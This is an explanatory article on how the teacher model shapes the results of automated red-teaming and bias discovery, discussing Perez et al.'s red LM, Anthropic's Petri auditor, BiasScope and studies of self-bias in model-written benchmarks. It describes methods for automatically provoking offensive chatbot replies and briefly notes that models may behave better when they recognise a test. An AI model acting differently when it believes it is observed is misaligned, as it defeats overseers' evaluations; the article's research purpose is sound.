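# Teacher-model dependence in automated red-teaming and bias discovery

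## How one model searches another for faults

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to look for faults in another. The name comes from security work, where a "red team" attacks its own side's defences to find the holes before an enemy does. Bias discovery is a related practice that looks for consistent preferences unrelated to merit, such as a grading model favouring long answers or a chatbot speaking worse of some groups of people than of others. In both practices, a model proposes what might be wrong, writes the test cases and often sorts and names the results, and people then read a list of faults. Researchers disagree about how much such a list describes the tested model and how much it reflects the model that did the searching.

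Developers hand this work to models mostly because people are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with 38,961 attacks, which took a large manual effort to produce. Perez, Huang and colleagues had already used a model and a one-line prompt to generate half a million test questions in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Anthropic gives much the same reason for Petri, the automated auditing tool it released in October 2025, saying that a current model has far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

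The *teacher* is the model that proposes faults, writes test cases or labels findings. Perez and colleagues call it the "red LM", and Anthropic calls it the "auditor". Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use "teacher" in *BIASSCOPE*, a tool for finding biases in grading models. Elsewhere in machine learning, a teacher is usually a large model whose outputs train a smaller one, but here the tested model need not learn anything from the teacher. The *target* is the model whose faults the developer wants to find. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares answers. A *candidate* is a possible fault that the teacher has proposed but nobody has tested yet. *Validation* means using the target's behaviour to decide whether to report the candidate.

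### One question, stage by stage

For example, a search might test whether a grading model favors longer answers. Developers use such models to rank chatbots and to supply training signals, so this bias would reward padding. The target in this example is itself a judge, since it is normally used for grading.

Before length can be tested, a researcher or the teacher has to propose it as a candidate. A researcher can take it from earlier literature. In a fully automated pipeline, the teacher is given the target's mistakes and the target's explanations of them, and generates candidates for what the mistakes have in common. The teacher has the most discretion at this step, because the pipeline never tests a candidate that the teacher doesn't produce.

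The teacher model can also write the tests. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand fifty answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. A grader without a length preference should call each original and its expansion a tie. The teacher chose the words that filled the extra space, and Soumik warns that this filler may not resemble the wordiness of human writers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five graders under test, so it graded answers it had expanded itself.

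The target here is the grader, which receives a question and two answers and returns "A", "B" or "tie". The teacher has no further influence on the run. In an audit with Petri, by contrast, the teacher takes part throughout the conversation. It sends messages, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach, so it controls what the target sees at every turn.

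Soumik scored each grader by subtracting the share of pairs in which it chose the shorter answer from the share in which it chose the longer one. Three graders leaned towards the longer answer, with scores of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for its smaller sibling Flash. The other two leaned slightly the other way, GPT-4o at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 at −0.12. On fifty pairs, +0.44 means that Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, while Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, which may be chance. A script can do this count, but it can also get it wrong. The longer answer came first in 34 of the fifty pairs, and Soumik confused position with length in the original analysis, which inflated the values.

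Scoring most chatbot faults requires a judge, since a script cannot reliably detect offensive or deceptive replies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Over half of those 18 used AI scorers, and none offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring. When the teacher model is also the judge, its judgements determine what counts as a failure.

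A positive score does not prove length bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. Validation has to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Soumik added 25 pairs, each comparing a complete answer with a version cut to roughly 40% of its length, and all five graders chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This control adds little for the three graders with positive scores, since a grader that only counted words would pass it too. It is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude, whose scores near or below zero might otherwise have meant that they could not tell a full answer from a thin one.

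Another way to validate is to remove the suspected cause. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four graders compare the results. Among these unpadded summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the pairs that the graders decided, and winner and loser differed by 13 to 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. A one-word difference can hardly explain the remaining preference, so something that tends to accompany length, perhaps fuller content, probably contributed to the 74% as well.

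Automated pipelines mostly use a simpler rule. Lai and colleagues accept a candidate bias if the target makes more errors after the teacher rewrites the wrong answers to display it. The teacher therefore also writes the validation tests, though the outcome depends on the target's verdicts.

The teacher describes each surviving finding and merges those with similar descriptions, so it decides whether "prefers longer answers" and "prefers more elaborate answers" are one fault or two. The report then lists these descriptions, usually with the size of each fault and some examples. Human reviewers often get involved only at this stage. In Petri, for instance, judge models score every transcript and put the most worrying ones first for people to read.

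### The first automated red team

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind described the basic three-stage method, in which a teacher model generates test cases, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. All three models came from the Gopher family. The target was a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, the teacher was also Gopher, and the classifier was a smaller Gopher trained on conversations in which people provoked chatbots.

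In "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models", researchers prompted a teacher model with the opening of a numbered list of "questions to ask someone" and kept half a million distinct questions. About 3.7% of these (18,444) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot being tested. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for questions that drew offensive replies, and the most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. That version mostly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

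The teacher and human testers found different failures. Of the hundred noun phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur at all in a dataset that paid human adversaries had produced, so the teacher covered topics that people had missed. But people provoked the chatbot more crudely. 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the teacher's first batch and at most 19% of any later batch.

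Perez and colleagues wrote that a biased teacher puts more probability on some topics and groups of people than on others, which narrows the tests. Their remedy was to generate many tests, aim prompts at particular subjects, and examine small clusters of failures as well as large ones. They also cautioned that if no test draws a harmful reply, this shows only that the target is probably low-risk on the kinds of cases tested. To find groups that the chatbot discussed offensively, they first had the teacher continue a list of "groups that should be treated with equal respect". It produced useful entries, but also "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch". They recommended treating such output as candidates for manual review.

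### Four ways a teacher can alter a report

An *artefact* is a reported fault that comes from the way the teacher wrote or labelled the tests. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a clear example using film reviews and a reward model, which gives answers a numerical score for use in training chatbots. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The rise came from the corrected spelling, since the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel. Someone comparing only the first two scores could wrongly conclude that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

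A *missed fault* is a real fault of the target that the pipeline does not report. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, the reverse of the classic bias. Suppose a teacher proposes only "prefers longer answers" and tests it by padding the wrong answers. A target that penalises length will make fewer errors than before, so validation will reject the candidate and the pipeline will not report the opposite preference. Poorly written tests can also hide a fault. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes auditors that filled gaps in vague instructions with unrealistic details. Such details can reveal the test to the target, and many capable models may behave better when they recognise one.

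The teacher model sometimes mislabels a real bias. In one run by Lai and colleagues, the biases listed for a single Llama model included length bias, explanation bias, elaboration bias and content bias. The definitions of the last three all describe a preference for more detail, but the merging step kept them as separate entries. A wrong label can suggest the wrong repair. For example, a developer who reads "length bias" may cap answer length, which will do little if the grader is really responding to visible explanation. Incomplete merging also inflates any count of a target's faults.

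The remaining effect is a wrong estimate of size or frequency. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define as the proportion of test cases that elicit the unwanted behaviour. The rate therefore depends on which cases the test writer includes. Perez and colleagues' rates of 3.7% and 40% are for the same chatbot, and neither is the rate at which it would offend ordinary users. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate that depends on a distribution of attack goals and a criterion of success. On their account, two rates are comparable when it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measure of its own quantity. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios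 could provoke a behaviour at all. Because it considers this number "largely arbitrary", it advises reading the scores mainly as comparisons between models.

Teacher-written tests can also improve an estimate. Reber and colleagues compared rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that unrequested changes such as corrected spelling would tend to cancel out. They estimated a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of existing long and short answers had suggested.

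### The chance that a real fault reaches the report

A little arithmetic shows how missed faults build up. For a real fault to appear in the report, the teacher must propose it, somebody (usually the teacher again) must write valid tests for it, and validation must accept it. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded:

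P(reported) = P(proposed) × P(valid tests, if proposed) × P(accepted, if validly tested)

Suppose two teachers examine the same target for the same fault. Both write valid tests 90% of the time, and validation accepts the fault 90% of the time. The only difference is that teacher A has an 80% chance of proposing the fault, while teacher B has a 10% chance.

| | Proposed | Valid tests | Accepted | Reported |
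|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Teacher B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

If the target had twenty such faults, teacher A's report would contain about thirteen of them on average, and teacher B's one or two. Even if every entry in both reports were correct, someone who read only teacher B's would think the target had far fewer faults. Even flawless testing and validation would raise teacher B's chance of reporting a given fault only from 0.08 to 0.10.

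## The case that the findings belong to the tested model

On one view, the faults that reach a report belong to the tested model. The teacher may have thought of a fault and written the tests for it, but the target gave the answers, and a target without the fault should pass however odd the teacher's guess was. Lai and colleagues explicitly defend this view in BiasScope, and they tested it by changing the teacher and keeping the target the same.

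Every target in BiasScope is a grading model that picks the better of two answers, and a bias is a feature of the writing that leads it to pick the worse one more often. The results therefore don't bear directly on chatbots that insult or deceive people, because testing for those behaviors requires someone to decide first what counts as a failure. BiasScope mostly avoids this problem by testing candidate biases on questions with objectively correct answers.

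### How BiasScope builds its list

A run starts with a library of seven known biases, such as length bias and authority bias (trusting an answer because it cites experts). The discovery stage uses RewardBench, which contains 2,985 questions about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer that people have checked. The validation stage uses JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o wrote 350 of these pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270.

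For each discovery pair, the program picks a bias from the library at random. The teacher rewrites the worse answer to display that bias and leaves the better answer unchanged. Its instructions require it to keep the final result word for word, barely change the length unless the bias concerns length, and avoid mentioning any bias. They also call for clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness.

The target then grades the pairs, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. The program keeps only the pairs that the target got wrong. For each one, it shows the target its own reasoning and asks it to explain its choice more fully, without revealing that the choice was wrong. Lai and colleagues call this "error cascading". They expect a model that elaborates on faulty reasoning to make further errors, and so to expose more of what attracted it to the wrong answer. The step helped a little. With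 it, the pipeline found 48 biases instead of 43 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and 27 instead of 25 in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

Next, the teacher reads the question, both answers, the target's choice and its explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. It can answer no, but if it answers yes, it names and defines the bias. It then compares the new biases with one another and with the library, and merges those it considers the same. Any remaining bias that isn't already in the library becomes a candidate.

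The teacher then rewrites the wrong answers throughout JudgeBench to display the candidate bias, which passes if the target's error rate goes up. For example, rewriting for "elaboration bias" raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, or about 63 more wrong verdicts in 620. The logic comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured twelve biases chosen in advance.

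Accepted biases go into the library. In the next round, the teacher can use them to rewrite the discovery pairs, which may lead the target to make new kinds of mistakes. The cycle repeats up to four times.

### Seven graders and one teacher

Lai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher in their main runs. The seven targets were small open models because running the whole pipeline on commercial models would have cost too much. In the table below, "after rewriting" is the target's average error rate across the biases that BiasScope accepted for it.

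| Target | Accepted biases | Errors before rewriting | Errors after rewriting | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |

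Errors rose by 6.9 points on average. BiasScope drops every candidate that fails to raise the error rate, so the average increase across the accepted ones must be positive, and only its size is informative.

The differences between targets are better evidence for the view. BiasScope used the same teacher, starting library and questions for all seven, yet the number of biases it accepted ranged from 14 to 48. Differences in general grading ability don't explain this range well. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B had similar error rates before any rewriting (between 43% and 46%), but BiasScope accepted 41, 27 and 19 biases for them, respectively. If the teacher had used a fixed list of biases and its rewrites had worked on any grader, the three counts should have been closer together.

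The results in mathematics also support it. Errors rose by 11.1 points on average, compared with 5.5 to 6.8 in coding, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. The teacher had instructions not to change the final answer, so a grader that had solved the problem would have had the same reason to reject a wrong answer before and after the rewrite. A changed verdict is therefore hard to describe as anything but a weakness in the grader. Lai and colleagues infer that easier domains are more vulnerable to bias, though a low starting error rate also leaves more room for a rise.

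Lai and colleagues also conclude that stronger graders are more stable, because the number of biases found in the Qwen2.5 models fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as size increased. The drop could partly reflect how many mistakes the teacher had to work from. A stronger grader presumably makes fewer mistakes in the discovery stage, which leaves the teacher fewer to name. The amount of material does affect the count. In a single round on a different dataset of about 9,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 11 biases from a quarter of the data and 21 from all of it.

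A low count of accepted biases doesn't mean that a grader is robust, either. Qwen2.5-14B had the fewest of the three models, but the rewrites increased its errors by more than twice as much as they did for the two smaller ones. A developer who used the count to choose the least biased model in the family would therefore have picked the one most affected by the rewrites.

Incomplete merging also affects these counts. The fourteen biases for Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was in the library from the start, and both "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

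### Whose words are the names?

The target produces the verdicts, but the names of the biases come partly from the teacher. Lai and colleagues list the biases discovered in five targets, two from runs with the usual starting library and three from runs that began with social biases such as gender stereotypes. "Confirmation bias", "action bias" and "moral licensing" (feeling entitled to behave badly after behaving well) appear in all five lists. Small graders may well share weaknesses, which could explain the overlap. But the prompt also asks the teacher whether a "cognitive bias" caused each mistake, and a model trained on a lot of popular psychology will readily produce these terms.

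The same name can also cover different behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B, "action bias" means preferring an answer that gives the solution outright over one that leaves the user something to do. For Qwen2.5-7B, it means preferring detailed steps the user can act on, even when doing so might be dangerous. Someone who counted matching names would conclude that these two graders share a fault.

Some of the bias names may come from the researchers' own wording. The researchers prompt the target to concentrate on "helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, and clarity" in its fuller explanation. The teacher reads that explanation before it names the bias, and the printed lists include an accuracy bias, a completeness bias and a clarity bias. If the target mentions completeness because of the prompt, the mention does not show that completeness decided its verdict.

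In a few entries the teacher seems to have misdescribed what the target did. The definition of "moral disengagement" for Qwen2.5-1.5B describes a model that chose to provide a template for unsolicited political messages, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had only graded two answers, neither of which it wrote. It did grade them incorrectly, and picking the more harmful answer may reflect a real tendency, but the definition attributes to it motives for writing that answer.

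None of this refutes a more careful version of the view. A defender can set aside the teacher's name for a feature and still argue that adding the feature made this target err more often. That defence depends entirely on the rewritten tests, which the teacher also produced.

### What happened when the teacher changed

Lai and colleagues recognised that the biases might come from the teacher, so they also ran BiasScope on two of the targets with two other teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, both open models from OpenAI. The table shows these runs alongside the main ones.

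| Target | Teacher | Accepted biases | Errors after rewriting | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 29 | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 53.8% | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 47.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 27 | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 56.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 50.6% | 7.2 |

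Lai and colleagues compare the two OpenAI models as teachers. GPT-OSS-20B, the less capable one, produced the shorter list of biases for both targets, 9 against 19 and 17 against 19. If the biases had come from the teacher, the less capable teacher should have introduced more spurious ones and produced the longer list. They conclude that the differences mainly reflect genuine biases in the targets. On their conference poster, they put it more strongly: "Stronger teachers reveal more real biases."

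BiasScope also reports that even the weaker teacher's rewrites raised the error rate above its starting level, by an average of 6.3 points according to the text (the figures in the table give 6.6). This adds little support because BiasScope accepts only biases that raise the error rate. Any teacher with at least one accepted bias would therefore show an increase, even if all its biases were spurious.

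### Why a weak teacher could report fewer biases either way

The comparison of list lengths needs more attention, because it carries most of the argument. The number of accepted biases has two parts:

accepted = (real biases proposed × share that pass) + (spurious biases proposed × share that pass)

A weaker teacher may propose more spurious biases, as Lai and colleagues reason. But a candidate bias passes only if the teacher can rewrite several hundred wrong answers in a way that misleads the target, and a weaker teacher is probably worse at this. Its candidates, both spurious and real, would then fail more often.

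Suppose that none of the candidate biases for Llama-3.1-8B is real, and that a candidate passes validation whenever the rewriting happens to make wrong answers more convincing in general. Suppose also that the larger teacher proposes 25 candidates, of which 76% pass, and the smaller one proposes 36, of which 25% pass. That gives 19 and 9 accepted biases, the counts that Lai and colleagues observed, and in this example the weaker teacher did propose more spurious biases, as they assumed. Different assumed numbers would give the same counts with every bias real, so the counts can't show whether the biases are real. Knowing how many of each teacher's candidates failed validation would narrow the possibilities, but for this experiment the paper reports only the accepted ones.

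Some evidence suggests that the quality of the writing matters. GPT-OSS-120B's accepted biases raised errors by 12.1 and 13.1 points, about twice as much as GPT-OSS-20B's 6.0 and 7.2. The larger model may have written more persuasive wrong answers, as instructed. Or it may have identified biases that the targets were more susceptible to, which is closer to what Lai and colleagues believe. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to have the larger model write the tests for the smaller model's nine Llama biases. If errors rose sharply, the smaller model's writing had been limiting the effect.

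The experiment also compares how many biases each teacher found without showing which ones, so we can't tell how much the two lists overlap. GPT-OSS-20B's nine could all be among GPT-OSS-120B's nineteen. The weaker teacher would then look like a less sensitive version of the stronger one, which would considerably strengthen the view that both were detecting properties of Llama. If the lists hardly overlapped, the choice of teacher would determine most of what the report contained.

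Even overlapping lists wouldn't settle whether the findings belong to the target, because OpenAI trained both models. If its training gave them a shared habit, such as a confident style of explanation that persuades small graders, that habit could appear in both lists and be mistaken for a property of the target.

The counts also change for reasons other than the choice of teacher. When Lai and colleagues kept the same teacher but postponed all validation to the last round, the count for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 27 to 21. The two OpenAI teachers differed by only two biases on that target. They differed by ten on Llama-3.1-8B, where postponing validation lowered the count by only two. But the paper reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the count would vary if the same teacher did the job again. The claim that a stronger teacher finds more biases depends largely on the Llama-3.1-8B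 comparison.

### The third teacher

The main runs complicate the ranking, because Qwen2.5-72B found 29 and 27 biases in the same two targets, roughly 50% more than GPT-OSS-120B's 19 and 19. Qwen2.5-72B came out in 2024, about a year before the OpenAI models, and few people would call it more capable than GPT-OSS-120B. If finding more biases meant a model was a better teacher, Qwen2.5-72B would be the best of the three.

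However, the settings may not match. The targets' starting error rates are identical in both sets of runs, which suggests the same validation data and grading procedure. But Lai and colleagues do not state whether the runs with the OpenAI teachers also had up to four rounds and the full discovery data. Either difference could matter a lot, given that a quarter of the data yielded about half as many biases for Llama in the single-round test. If the settings match, the number of biases does not follow the teacher's ability. Otherwise, the 29 and 27 cannot be ranked against the other counts, and the case for stronger teachers again rests on the OpenAI pair.

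The effect sizes are also hard to treat as measurements of the target. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-OSS-20B as the teacher lowered the average rise in Llama's errors from 10.8 points to 6.0, but increased the rise for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.7 to 7.2. Llama therefore looks more than twice as susceptible as Qwen2.5-7B in the first set of runs, but slightly less susceptible in the second. The two sets of runs don't contradict each other, because each average covers a different list of biases, but they show that the size of the rise depends on the combination of teacher and target.

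The family relationships among these models could also matter. Preference leakage is a grader's tendency to favour material from a related model, and in the main runs an Alibaba teacher wrote the tests for four Alibaba targets. Lai and colleagues think they have avoided the problem because the teacher does "reasoning-based analysis" and makes no subjective judgements of preference. This fairly describes the step where the teacher names a bias, but not the rewriting step, where the teacher produces the text that the target may favour.

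The paper's data are mildly reassuring on this point. If Qwen2.5-7B strongly favored text by the larger Qwen2.5-72B, that teacher's rewrites should have misled it most. They misled it least, by 4.7 points, compared with 13.1 and 7.2 for the two unrelated teachers. The comparison is rough because each teacher tested its own set of biases, but it gives no hint that similarity between the two Qwen models explains the main results.

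### What the verdicts do establish

The experiment with different teachers is thus weaker evidence than Lai and colleagues suggest, but some of their results are difficult to explain without a real weakness in the target. Several error rates, for example, exceeded 50%. If the rewriting had merely confused the grader, its error rate would have drifted towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong answer 56.5% of the time, which is about 40 more errors in 620 pairs than guessing would produce. The rewriting must have made it favour the wrong answers. The correct answers had not changed, and the teacher was instructed to leave the wrong results wrong, so the errors reveal a real flaw in Qwen2.5-7B that matters to any developer who relies on it for grading.

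It is less certain what attracted the grader. It may have been the named bias each time, or the general fluency of text that a much larger model wrote to persuade. The grading prompt may also have contributed, because its criterion is "more helpful/accurate", while the scoring counts only correctness. A grader that picks a wrong but well-explained answer over a correct, terse one fails the test, even if it chose that answer for being more helpful.

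Results from other methods can help show whether the findings belong to the tested model, because those methods don't share BiasScope's teacher or prompts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that explains why a reward model scores one answer above another. The system generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model built on Mistral-7B. It filtered the explanations with counterfactual checks, which test whether the preference changes when the supposed cause does, and grouped the rest into six suspected weaknesses. These included preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Close equivalents appear in BiasScope's lists, which include "elaboration bias" for three targets and "formality bias", a preference for sophisticated wording, for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

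When two pipelines find similar weaknesses, a quirk of Qwen2.5-72B becomes a less likely explanation. The agreement is still weaker evidence than a replication, because the two pipelines examined different targets. Researchers have also written for years about graders favoring long, polished answers, so any language model trained on that work might suggest this bias. Agreement on a previously undescribed bias would be stronger evidence.

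Researchers can also look for biases without having a teacher rewrite anything. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, took more than 27,000 pairs of existing responses from human preference datasets and collected three language models' verdicts on them. They then searched the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style, for features that predicted which response a grader would choose. The best method was the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Its features were much easier to interpret than those from other methods and predicted the graders' decisions about as well. The researchers did not need to start with a list of biases, and they could compare the graders with human annotators.

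A teacher's prose can't have created a preference that shows up in answers no teacher rewrote. But features of existing answers, such as length and content, vary together, so a feature that predicts a grader's choice may not have caused it. Rewriting one feature at a time is meant to solve that problem, provided the teacher changes only what it is told to change. If the same grader showed a bias both in an analysis like Wedgwood and colleagues' and in BiasScope's rewritten tests, that bias would be much harder to attribute to the teacher than anything in the comparison of 9 with 19.

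## The case that tests carry the mark of the model that wrote them

In BiasScope, the teacher writes the text that the target judges. On the opposing view, the teacher's usual topics, phrasing and mistakes enter the tests along with the suspected fault, so part of any result reflects the teacher. One way to check for this is to run the teacher on its own test alongside other models. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on tests it wrote or graded itself.

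Two studies measured self-bias in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Their results are scores, not lists of faults, so applying them to red-teaming requires some argument.

### Three models take each other's translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write translation tests. Each model wrote 200 passages in each of four languages with fairly little training text: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. The prompts varied the passages' topic, style and length. All three models then translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote each passage graded its translations from 1 to 6.

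The researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best. They defined self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − [sum of θ(i, j) over the other models j] / (n − 1)

Here θ(i, j) is model i's average rank on the test that model j wrote and graded, and n is the number of models. A negative result means the model did better on its own test. The table gives averages over the four languages.

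| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Every model came first on its own test, though at most one can be the best translator. Claude came last on both of the other tests, so a developer deciding whether to use Claude would reach opposite conclusions from Claude's test and GPT's.

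The effect varied by language. In Bemba, Gemini and Claude had self-biases of −0.591 and −0.617, but in Kurdish, Gemini had almost none (0.005). Xu and colleagues suspect that Gemini writes more varied Kurdish because it was trained on more Kurdish text.

### Writing the test and grading it

The researchers kept the models' passages but used MetricX-QE, a specialised translation-scoring model outside the three families, to grade the translations and so isolate the effect of writing. They also had the models grade translations of human-written passages to isolate the effect of grading.

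| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Models that both wrote and graded had significantly more self-bias than models that only wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. Claude's results fit that conclusion, but Gemini and GPT showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both. The results for these two conditions aren't strictly comparable because the passages differed, but they suggest that grading contributes more to self-bias than writing, at least for these models.

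Newer evidence suggests that grading also depends on the model doing it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions, including answers from their own models. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

But a judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be unsure which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily judges voted for their own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the four earlier studies they reproduced, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference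 to uncertainty, though about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

This objection is weaker against the translation results. A grader that scored at random would help the weakest translator and hurt the strongest, but it wouldn't consistently rank its own translations first. The cause also matters less for finding faults than for studying self-preference. If a grader approves the target's wrong answer, the pipeline misses the fault, whether the grader favoured its own work or failed to notice the error.

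### Why authors do well on their own passages

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage a model gains from writing the passages. One is that models avoid text they translate badly. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation with each passage. When the researchers asked for the passage alone, the translations got worse. The average error score for Gemini's Bemba passages was 2.73 with a reference and 8.49 without, while Claude's hardly changed (3.89 and 4.07). Having to supply a translation seems to have led Gemini to write passages it could translate.

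However, avoidance can't explain most of the self-bias. Passages that are easier for Gemini may be easier for its rivals too, and self-bias persisted when the models wrote no references. In Bemba, the bias shrank slightly for Gemini (from −0.591 to −0.515) but grew for GPT (from −0.202 to −0.253) and Claude (from −0.617 to −0.763).

The other explanation is that when a model knows a language poorly, it may reuse a few patterns, which it then translates better than other models do. The researchers compared each passage with the five most similar passages by the same model and the five most similar by each of the others, using a score for shared sequences of characters. In Bemba, GPT's passages scored 37.8 against its own other passages, but 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. For all three models, passages were most similar to others by the same model, even though they covered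 different topics.

About 22% of Gemini's passages and 6% of GPT's broke down, repeating the same phrases at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara passages, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the repetition as "carrying out various other activities". Gemini cleaned up its own broken passages slightly more often than the other translators did, but the difference was only two to five passages per language. None of Claude's passages broke down, yet Claude had the largest self-bias of the three, so something else must explain its bias.

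A filtering experiment gives better evidence that habits matter. From each model's 200 passages, the researchers selected the 50 that most resembled the model's other passages, the 50 that least resembled them, and 50 at random. They graded the translations with MetricX-QE.

| Passages selected | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
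| 50 least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Choosing varied passages reduced self-bias for all three models but removed it only for Claude. It helped less when the models also did the grading. In that case, Claude's self-bias fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT's only from −0.280 to −0.265. More varied tests seem to do little about a grader that favours its own translations.

If habit is the cause, self-bias should fade in languages that the models write well, and it mostly does. When the same models wrote English passages for translation into Bemba and Aymara, their self-biases lay between −0.15 and 0.14, with no consistent direction. When Xu and colleagues had the models write and grade general chatbot questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English and Korean. GPT-4.1 was an exception, since its self-bias was about the same in English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208)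 and Bemba (−0.218).

A larger study, mostly of newer models, also found that models gain little on average from answering their own questions when other models grade the answers. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and grade one another. Excluding self-grades, models scored an average of only 0.039 points higher on their own questions, on a ten-point scale. The difference ranged from 0.41 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.47 lower for Grok 4.1 Fast.

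Perez et al. and Lai et al. ran their searches in English, where this evidence suggests the teacher leaves a fainter mark on its tests. But a fluent teacher can still write repetitive questions. For example, many of the questions from Perez et al.'s most aggressive teacher used the word "invisible."

### Peers as a substitute for the truth

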